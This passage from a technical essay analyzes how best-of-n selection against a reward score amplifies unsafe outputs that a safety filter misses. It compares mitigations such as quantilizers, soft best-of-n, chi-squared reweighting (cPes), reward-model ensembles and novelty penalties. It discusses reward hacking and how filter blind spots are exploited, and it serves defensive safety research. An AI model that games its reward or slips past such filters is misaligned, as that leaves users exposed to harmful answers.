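He et al. tested six pairs of models on excerpts from 16 novels. With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model, they looked at settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two. The best of these settings scored 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, and 53% of the factual claims in its generated biographies were supported. The strongest competing method scored 3.77 and 44%, and the safe model alone scored 3.0 and 9%. Decoding took about 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone.

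The limit K constrains long copied passages much more than short dangerous statements. If the safe model gives some event the probability q, the combined system can give it at most

$$\frac{K + \log 2}{\log(1/q)}$$

If the safe model gives each token of a particular 100-token passage a probability of 5%, log(1/q) for the passage is about 300. The smallest allowance that He and colleagues tried was 0.1 nats per token for up to 200 tokens, which makes K equal to 20 and limits the passage's probability to 7%. If the safe model gives a piece of bad advice once in 1,000 answers, log(1/q) is only 6.9. The formula then gives a value above 1, so the advice could appear every time.

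He and colleagues also describe a version that limits the worst case instead of the average, so that no output can become more than e^K times as likely as under the safe model. If K were 2 nats, bad advice with a probability of 0.1% under the safe model could rise to at most 0.7%, compared with 39% under the average version. Choosing the highest-scoring of n outputs from the worst-case version could then multiply the probability of bad advice by up to n. But 2 nats over 200 tokens would be a tenth of the smallest allowance in their main experiments, so it would leave little room to benefit from the stronger model.

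All this depends on the safe model being safe in the relevant sense. Openly licensed text can contain outdated medical advice, and a small model can get a dose wrong even if the mistake isn't in its training data. Preventing harm in general would require a safe model trained on data without harmful content, and deciding what to exclude would probably require a classifier or human judgment. The method also needs both models' next-token probabilities. It is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens, though He and colleagues offer a slower version that works byte by byte. They suggest using the method to enforce other safety policies, but their experiments cover only copying.

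### Training the filter on its own mistakes

Operators can also improve the filter itself. In an early example, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt. People searched for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers added these to its training data. Contractors could still find new failures afterwards, but each took about twice as long to find (26 minutes instead of 13 with a tool that helped them, and 44 instead of 20 without it). The added training did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text.

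In filtered best-of-n, the filter failures that matter most are the ones that score highest, and selecting the highest-scoring candidate that passes the filter tends to expose them. An operator can run the system at a large n, have people label the selected responses, and retrain the filter on the unsafe ones. Each unsafe response should go into the training data with a safe candidate for the same prompt that scored nearly as high. Otherwise the filter may learn to reject fluent, detailed responses instead of detecting what makes some of them unsafe, such as a missing warning about paracetamol.

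Such a repair may be incomplete, as it was when Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET. But even a perfect repair can look like a failure at first. Suppose a filter has ten kinds of blind spot, each letting through unsafe outputs that make up 0.1% of accepted outputs, and all of these unsafe outputs outscore every safe one. The operator repairs the blind spots one at a time without creating new ones.

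| Blind spots left | Best of 256 accepted candidates is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 10 | 92% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0 | 0% |

The first repair to the filter hardly changes the unsafe rate at a large n, because another kind of unsafe output is usually selected instead. The filter is strictly better than before, even though its blind spot seems to have moved. The last repairs reduce this rate the most, so an operator who judges each repair only by it might give up too early.

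Retraining sometimes does move a blind spot, because it changes the filter's ratings of other texts. Running the old and new filters on the same labeled pools shows whether this happened. Suppose the old filter accepts 50 unsafe outputs and the new one accepts 40. If all 40 are among the original 50, retraining removed ten mistakes and added none. If only 25 are, it removed 25 and added 15, and the system could become less safe if those 15 score higher. The pools should include prompts that weren't used in retraining, and should keep the outputs that the old filter rejected, because only those can become new false acceptances.

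## Limiting how hard the decoder selects on the score

An operator can also leave the filter as it is and select less aggressively on the score. This reduces amplification, the extra risk that selection adds, but not contamination, the share of accepted outputs that are unsafe. If that share is too high, even a random choice among the accepted outputs is too risky, and none of the methods below will help.

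### Fewer candidates

The simplest method is to rank fewer candidates. If 1% of accepted outputs are unsafe, ranking four of them raises the unsafe rate to at most about 4%, while ranking 100 could raise it to as much as about 63%.

A small n also makes a filtered system abstain more often. If the filter accepts 5% of the outputs for some prompt, a system that draws four will abstain 81% of the time. The operator can avoid this by drawing until the filter has accepted four candidates, up to a limit of perhaps 256 draws, and ranking only those four. The system then abstains as rarely as it would with 256 draws, but the selection pressure stays at that of best-of-4.

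Choosing from fewer candidates lowers output quality when the score is accurate. If the score is also normally distributed, the best of four candidates averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100.

### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and returns one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). At λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. At λ = 2, a candidate that scores one point higher than another is 7.4 times as likely to be returned. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which proposed the method, defines λ inversely, so smaller values select harder. Operators copying a setting therefore need to know which convention it uses.

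For a fixed λ, as n grows, the method converges to the distribution that best trades off average score against KL divergence from the base model. Selection pressure therefore levels off, but it can still be high enough to be dangerous. In the toy problem of Wachi and colleagues, 2.5% of accepted outputs are unsafe, and their scores vary much more than those of safe outputs. If a group's scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, weighting each output by e^(λ·score) multiplies the group's total weight by e^(λμ + λ²σ²/2). With very many candidates, this gives the following rates of unsafe outputs.

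| λ | Unsafe share of answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% |
| 0.6 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 5 | 99.5% |

The larger spread of the unsafe scores has little effect when λ is small but determines the outcome when λ is large. Khalaf and colleagues first convert scores to quantiles between 0 and 1, which removes the influence of extreme values. With very many candidates, selection can then make an output at most λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) times as likely as it was before selection, which is about 5 times for λ = 5.

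Best-of-Poisson has a single setting, the mean μ of a Poisson distribution. It draws a number from that distribution, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. μ can take any positive value, so the operator can adjust the selection pressure in small steps. When scores are expressed as quantiles, the method's trade-off between score and KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the best possible.

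Best-of-Poisson offers little more protection against a filter's mistakes than best-of-n does. It multiplies the probability of an output at score quantile u by (μu + 1)e^(μ(u−1)). At u = 1 this factor is μ + 1, the average number of candidates, so the highest-scoring output's probability increases by the same factor as under best-of-n with n = μ + 1.

### Finding the setting with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues also provide HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the n, λ or μ with the highest average true quality. It needs a sample of outputs with both a score and a true-quality label, which could come from a stronger model. It converts the scores to quantiles, estimates how average quality changes with the setting, and searches for the point where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, with q(u) as the average quality at quantile u, the equation is

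$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The first test of soft best-of-n used an artificial failure. It took 60,000 responses generated for one prompt and set true quality equal to the score, except among the top-scoring responses, where quality fell as the score rose. Even when only the top 5% were affected, soft best-of-n with the best λ reached about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 candidates onward. With trained reward models, soft best-of-n matched the peak quality of ordinary best-of-n without the later decline. Where the score conflicted with true quality from the start, the best λ was zero.

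The calibration happens once, but it can require many labels if the goal is safety. Distinguishing an unsafe rate of 1.4% from one of 2.5% takes about 1,200 labeled outputs per setting if the samples are independent. Because HedgeTune relies on the curve having only one turning point, an operator who has the labels should also plot the whole curve.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed an early form of bounded selection in a 2016 workshop paper on quantilizers. MIRI, the research institute where she worked, quoted the abstract in its announcement, *New paper* (2015). In the abstract's example, a system told to make money on the stock market might crash the market because its goal doesn't mention crashes. A maximizer pursues such a goal to the extreme, while a q-quantilizer picks a random action from the top fraction q of a base distribution.

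A filtered decoder can limit selection by drawing a large pool, ranking the accepted candidates by score and returning a random one from, say, the top 10%. Outputs in that group become ten times as likely as under random choice among the accepted candidates, and all others are excluded. If the decoder chooses from the top fraction q, no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely. So if the contamination (the unsafe share of accepted outputs) is κ, the unsafe rate is at most κ/q for any pool size. The next table applies this to the toy problem.

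| Share of accepted outputs kept (q) | Highest possible unsafe rate | Unsafe rate in the toy problem |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 25% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 100% | 34% |

The limit holds however wrong the score is, but it is only useful if the base distribution rarely produces the failure. The forum post *when to use quantilization* illustrates this assumption with a teacher who may forget to penalize some mistakes but shouldn't forget those she often makes herself. For the question about paracetamol, the base model must rarely write a dangerous answer that passes the filter. If a fifth of accepted answers overlook the paracetamol in the cold remedy, every answer a 10% quantilizer returns could make that mistake.

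Best-of-19 and a 10% quantilizer both return outputs at the 95th score percentile on average. But best-of-19 can make the highest-scoring output up to 19 times as likely as it is under the base model, while the quantilizer can make it at most ten times as likely. However, the quantilizer samples from the top 10% without regard to score differences within it.

### Coverage, and why more candidates can hurt

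Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze selection with a quantity called the coverage coefficient. Let π₀ be the base model's distribution and π the distribution of the outputs that some method returns. The coefficient is

$$C_\pi = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}$$

C is the factor by which π changes an output's probability relative to the base model π₀, averaged over the outputs that π returns. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same factor. If π equals π₀, C is 1. If π is an ideal method that returns only excellent answers, a small C means the base model already writes such answers fairly often, so it "covers" them well.

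For best-of-n, the factor at score quantile u is n·u^(n−1), a formula that *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) also uses. Averaging it over the winners means weighting it by the same factor again, which gives

$$C = \int_0^1 \left(n\,u^{n-1}\right)^2 du = \frac{n^2}{2n-1} \approx \frac{n}{2}$$

The coefficient is 8.3 for 16 candidates and 128 for 256. Best-of-Poisson with an average of 16 candidates has almost the same value, 8.0.

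Coverage, C, limits how much the score's errors can grow under selection. If the score has a root-mean-square error of ε on the base model's outputs, its average error on the returned outputs is at most ε√C. With ε = 0.05 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.14 for best-of-16 and 0.57 for best-of-256. This is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the loss from best-of-n grows roughly as ε√n.

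More candidates also raise the chance that the pool contains an excellent answer. In one analysis, the loss compared with an ideal method has one part that shrinks roughly as 1/n and another that grows as √n. Even at the best n, the upper bound on the loss is on the order of ε^(2/3), and best-of-n provably loses this much on some problems. The best possible guarantee for any method is on the order of ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an ε of 0.001 gives a loss of 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best possible method.

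Best-of-n falls short of the better rate because n determines both how many good answers the system finds and how hard it selects on the score. It does reach that rate under the stricter condition that the ideal method makes no single output much more likely than the base model does. In that case, a well-chosen n may be enough.

### Reweighting with a χ² penalty

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the two roles of n. It aims for the distribution that maximizes the average score minus (β/2)(C − 1). The quantity C − 1 is the χ² divergence from the base model, and a larger β means more restraint. The solution multiplies each output's probability by

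$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(y)-\ell}{\beta}\right)$$

where r is the score and the level ℓ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm estimates ℓ from n candidates and then draws a new batch. It accepts each new candidate with a probability proportional to its weight and returns the first one it accepts.

The weight rises linearly with the score. If scores span a range R, no output becomes more than 1 + R/β times as likely. Under a KL penalty, the weight rises exponentially and can reach e^(R/β). With R = 4 and β = 1, the limit is 5 for the linear weight and about 55 for the exponential one.

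For any fixed β and a large enough n, the loss stays below a limit that doesn't depend on n. With the best β, this limit is on the order of ε√C*, where C* is the coverage coefficient of the ideal method, and no method can guarantee a better order. But the best β is about ε/√C*, and operators usually know neither ε nor C*. Quality can still fall as n grows, but not below the level the theorem guarantees.

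On Cobbe and colleagues' word problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the χ² method avoided the decline. Yu and colleagues, including Adam Block, who also worked on the χ² method, call it overly conservative in practice. They say it struggled to beat best-of-n with the best choice of n for most models because its penalty discourages all unusual outputs equally, whether or not their scores are likely to be wrong.

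### A bounded sampler for filtered outputs

Wachi and colleagues apply the same reweighting to the outputs that a filter accepts. They call the method constrained pessimistic sampling, or cPes. The operator chooses β and a fixed range for the scores in advance, and the system then follows these steps:

1. Draw n candidates and drop those that the filter rejects. If none remain, abstain.
2. Clip the scores, which means replacing any score outside the range with the nearest limit.
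3. Reweight by finding the level ℓ at which max(0, (clipped score − ℓ)/β) averages 1 over the accepted candidates.
4. Sample one accepted candidate with probability proportional to its weight.

Clipping keeps a single very large score from widening the range of scores and weakening the guarantee. Suppose four accepted candidates have clipped scores of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 3.5. The choice of β changes their probabilities as follows.

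| β | Score 0.5 | Score 0.8 | Score 1.0 | Score 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 14% | 76% |
| 4 | 19% | 21% | 22% | 38% |

Selection is limited much more strongly in a large pool. With a range of 4 and β = 1, no candidate can have more than five times the average weight, so the top candidate of 400 accepted has at most a 1.25% chance of being selected.

The theorem behind cPes covers any method that selects among accepted outputs. If C is now the method's coverage coefficient relative to a random accepted output, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that

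$$|P(\text{unsafe}) - \kappa| \le \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

For cPes, C − 1 is at most R/β, so the unsafe rate among its answers is at most κ + √((R/β)·κ(1−κ)) for every n. For best-of-n, C grows with the number of accepted candidates, and with κ = 2.5% the corresponding bound reaches 100%, making it useless, at about 80 accepted candidates.

With scores in the toy problem clipped to between 0 and 4 and β = 1, the bound is 0.34. For an operator who knows the filter's average error and acceptance rate but not the contamination, the paper's looser version of the bound gives about 0.45. The measured rate stayed between 0.015 and 0.024 for every n up to 8,192.

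A step in the published proof gives a tighter bound. Since no weight exceeds 1 + R/β, the unsafe rate can't exceed κ(1 + R/β), which is 12.5% here. Whenever this bound is below 100%, it is also below the published one.

| Method | Published bound | κ(1 + R/β) | Measured unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| cPes, β = 1 | 34% | 12.5% | 1.5–2.4% |
| cPes, β = 0.2 | 72% | 52.5% | about 2.4–3.1% at large n |
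| cPes, β = 0.1 | none | none | 4.2% at n = 8,192 |
| cPes, β = 0.02 | none | none | 15.2% at n = 8,192 |
| Filtered best-of-n | none | none | 99.96% at n = 8,192 |

As β shrinks, cPes approaches filtered best-of-n and the same failure returns, but even at β = 0.02 its failure rate is far lower than that of filtered best-of-n. β has the same units as the score, so multiplying every score and clipping limit by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A β chosen for one reward model therefore can't be used with another without rescaling.

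The toy problem can't show how much quality this restraint loses, because every safe output in it has the same true quality, 0.8. For a rough idea of the loss when quality varies, suppose that the score is perfectly accurate, its values are standard normal, and clipping affects almost none of them. With a large pool of candidates, cPes with β = 1 returns outputs 0.82 standard deviations above average, slightly less than the best of three candidates. With β = 0.2, the gain is 1.55 standard deviations, about the same as the best of ten. Drawing more candidates doesn't raise these figures.

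In the language-model experiments with the Beaver reward model, cPes's unsafe rate stayed closer to that of random selection than filtered best-of-n's did, and its ratings from gpt-5-mini fell less. With the Skywork reward model, filtered best-of-n was safer. At n = 256, 6.8% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 8.7% for cPes. Skywork tends to give its highest scores to safe outputs, and cPes selects less strongly on those scores.

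### Ensembles of reward models

An operator can make the score more cautious instead of weakening the selection, for example by training several reward models and ranking outputs by the average or the lowest of their scores. An output that only one model overrates then gains little. Coste and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that this reduces overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

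The benefit of averaging several models' scores depends on whether the models make different errors. If quality and a single model's error both have a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an average quality of 1.77. Averaging the scores of five models with independent errors raises this to 2.29. If half of the error variance is common to all the models, five models raise it only to 1.98, and adding more models cannot raise it above 2.05.

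Even if the scores' errors are independent, averaging the scores may only delay failure until there are more candidates. In the toy problem, averaging five independent scores would divide the noise in both groups by about 2.2. With 1,024 candidates, the highest safe score would then average about 1.07 and the highest unsafe one 0.89, so a safe output would usually be selected. With 8,192 candidates, those averages would rise to 1.12 and 1.29, and the selected output would usually be unsafe.

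Shared errors are likely when all the models learn from the same kind of labels. In an ensemble trained only on helpfulness, like those of Tanwar and Atanasova, almost all the models would give the higher score to the harmful answer to a dangerous request, so taking the lowest score wouldn't help. Adding models trained on harmlessness would introduce disagreement, but these models also score good answers to harmless requests too low. Each added model also has to score every candidate, so an ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation as a single model of the same size.

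### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Yu and colleagues lower the score of outputs that look unusual, a method they call caution. The system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error of the small network described earlier from each candidate's score, then returns the candidate with the highest result. The extra computation per candidate is of the same order as the computation needed to score it.

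They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two other problem sets. The next table shows accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Problem set | Score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the score and penalty combined peaked at 82.6%, compared with 79.3% for the score alone at its best n. The combined method's accuracy at 512 candidates was 1.5 points below its peak, although the paper describes steady improvement with n. On the other two datasets, the penalty alone did better than the combination, so adding the penalty did not make a poor score useful there.

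The GSM8K results did not depend on a precise choice of penalty weight. Weights from 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 means score only and 1 means penalty only, gave 80–81% accuracy at n = 512. When the small network predicted the outputs of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's representations, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 75%. A more complex predictor did slightly worse than a simple one, although its prediction error was lower. The researchers think it became too good at predicting unusual answers, which made them harder to detect.

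In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the solution lacked the required answer format. In another example, the penalty moved a short, correct solution in the right format from 976th to first. Part of the gain may come from detecting badly formatted answers, which matters less for tasks without a fixed format.

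These tests all used reasoning problems, though Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety. The method could help if unsafe outputs are rare and unlike the base model's usual ones. But an answer about paracetamol can omit the warning and still be ordinary in style. If the base model usually complies with a harmful request, a refusal is unusual, and the penalty could lower its rank. Operators should therefore check how the penalty ranks known false acceptances before relying on it.

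### Choosing a method

If labels on the stored pools show that the highest-scoring outputs are mostly safe, the operator should keep using filtered best-of-n, with n no larger than the largest value tested. Selecting less strongly on the score would then return more unsafe outputs, as it did with Skywork.

If unsafe outputs dominate, the operator should try another score first, since replacing Beaver with Skywork roughly halved the unsafe rate at n = 256. If no better score is available, they can use the labels to choose n, λ or β, and then test that setting on fresh prompts.

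Operators often have too few labels to compare the upper tails of the score distributions for safe and unsafe outputs, but they can still limit the worst case if they know roughly what share of accepted outputs are unsafe. For example, if that share is at most 0.5% and the operator can tolerate an unsafe rate of 2%, the decoder can stay within that rate by making no accepted output more than four times as likely as it would be under random choice. Several methods can meet this limit, and they differ in the average score of the outputs they return.

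| Method, applied to score quantiles | Setting | Average score quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 0.50 |
| Soft best-of-n, very large pool | λ = 3.9 | 0.77 |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 3 | 0.77 |
| Best-of-n | 4 accepted candidates | 0.80 |
| χ² reweighting, very large pool | β = 0.125 | 0.83 |
| Quantilizer | q = 25% | 0.88 |

The quantilizer reaches the highest average because every output in its top quarter becomes exactly four times as likely. Best-of-4 scores lower but needs only four accepted candidates, the fewest in the table after random choice. An operator with no safety labels can still limit amplification to a factor of four, but won't know what rate that factor multiplies.

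Contamination and upper tails also vary between prompts, so the limit can vary too. An operator might use filtered best-of-n for programming questions, where tests have shown that the highest-scoring outputs are safe. For questions about medicines, the operator might rank only four accepted candidates until there are enough labels to compare the tails.
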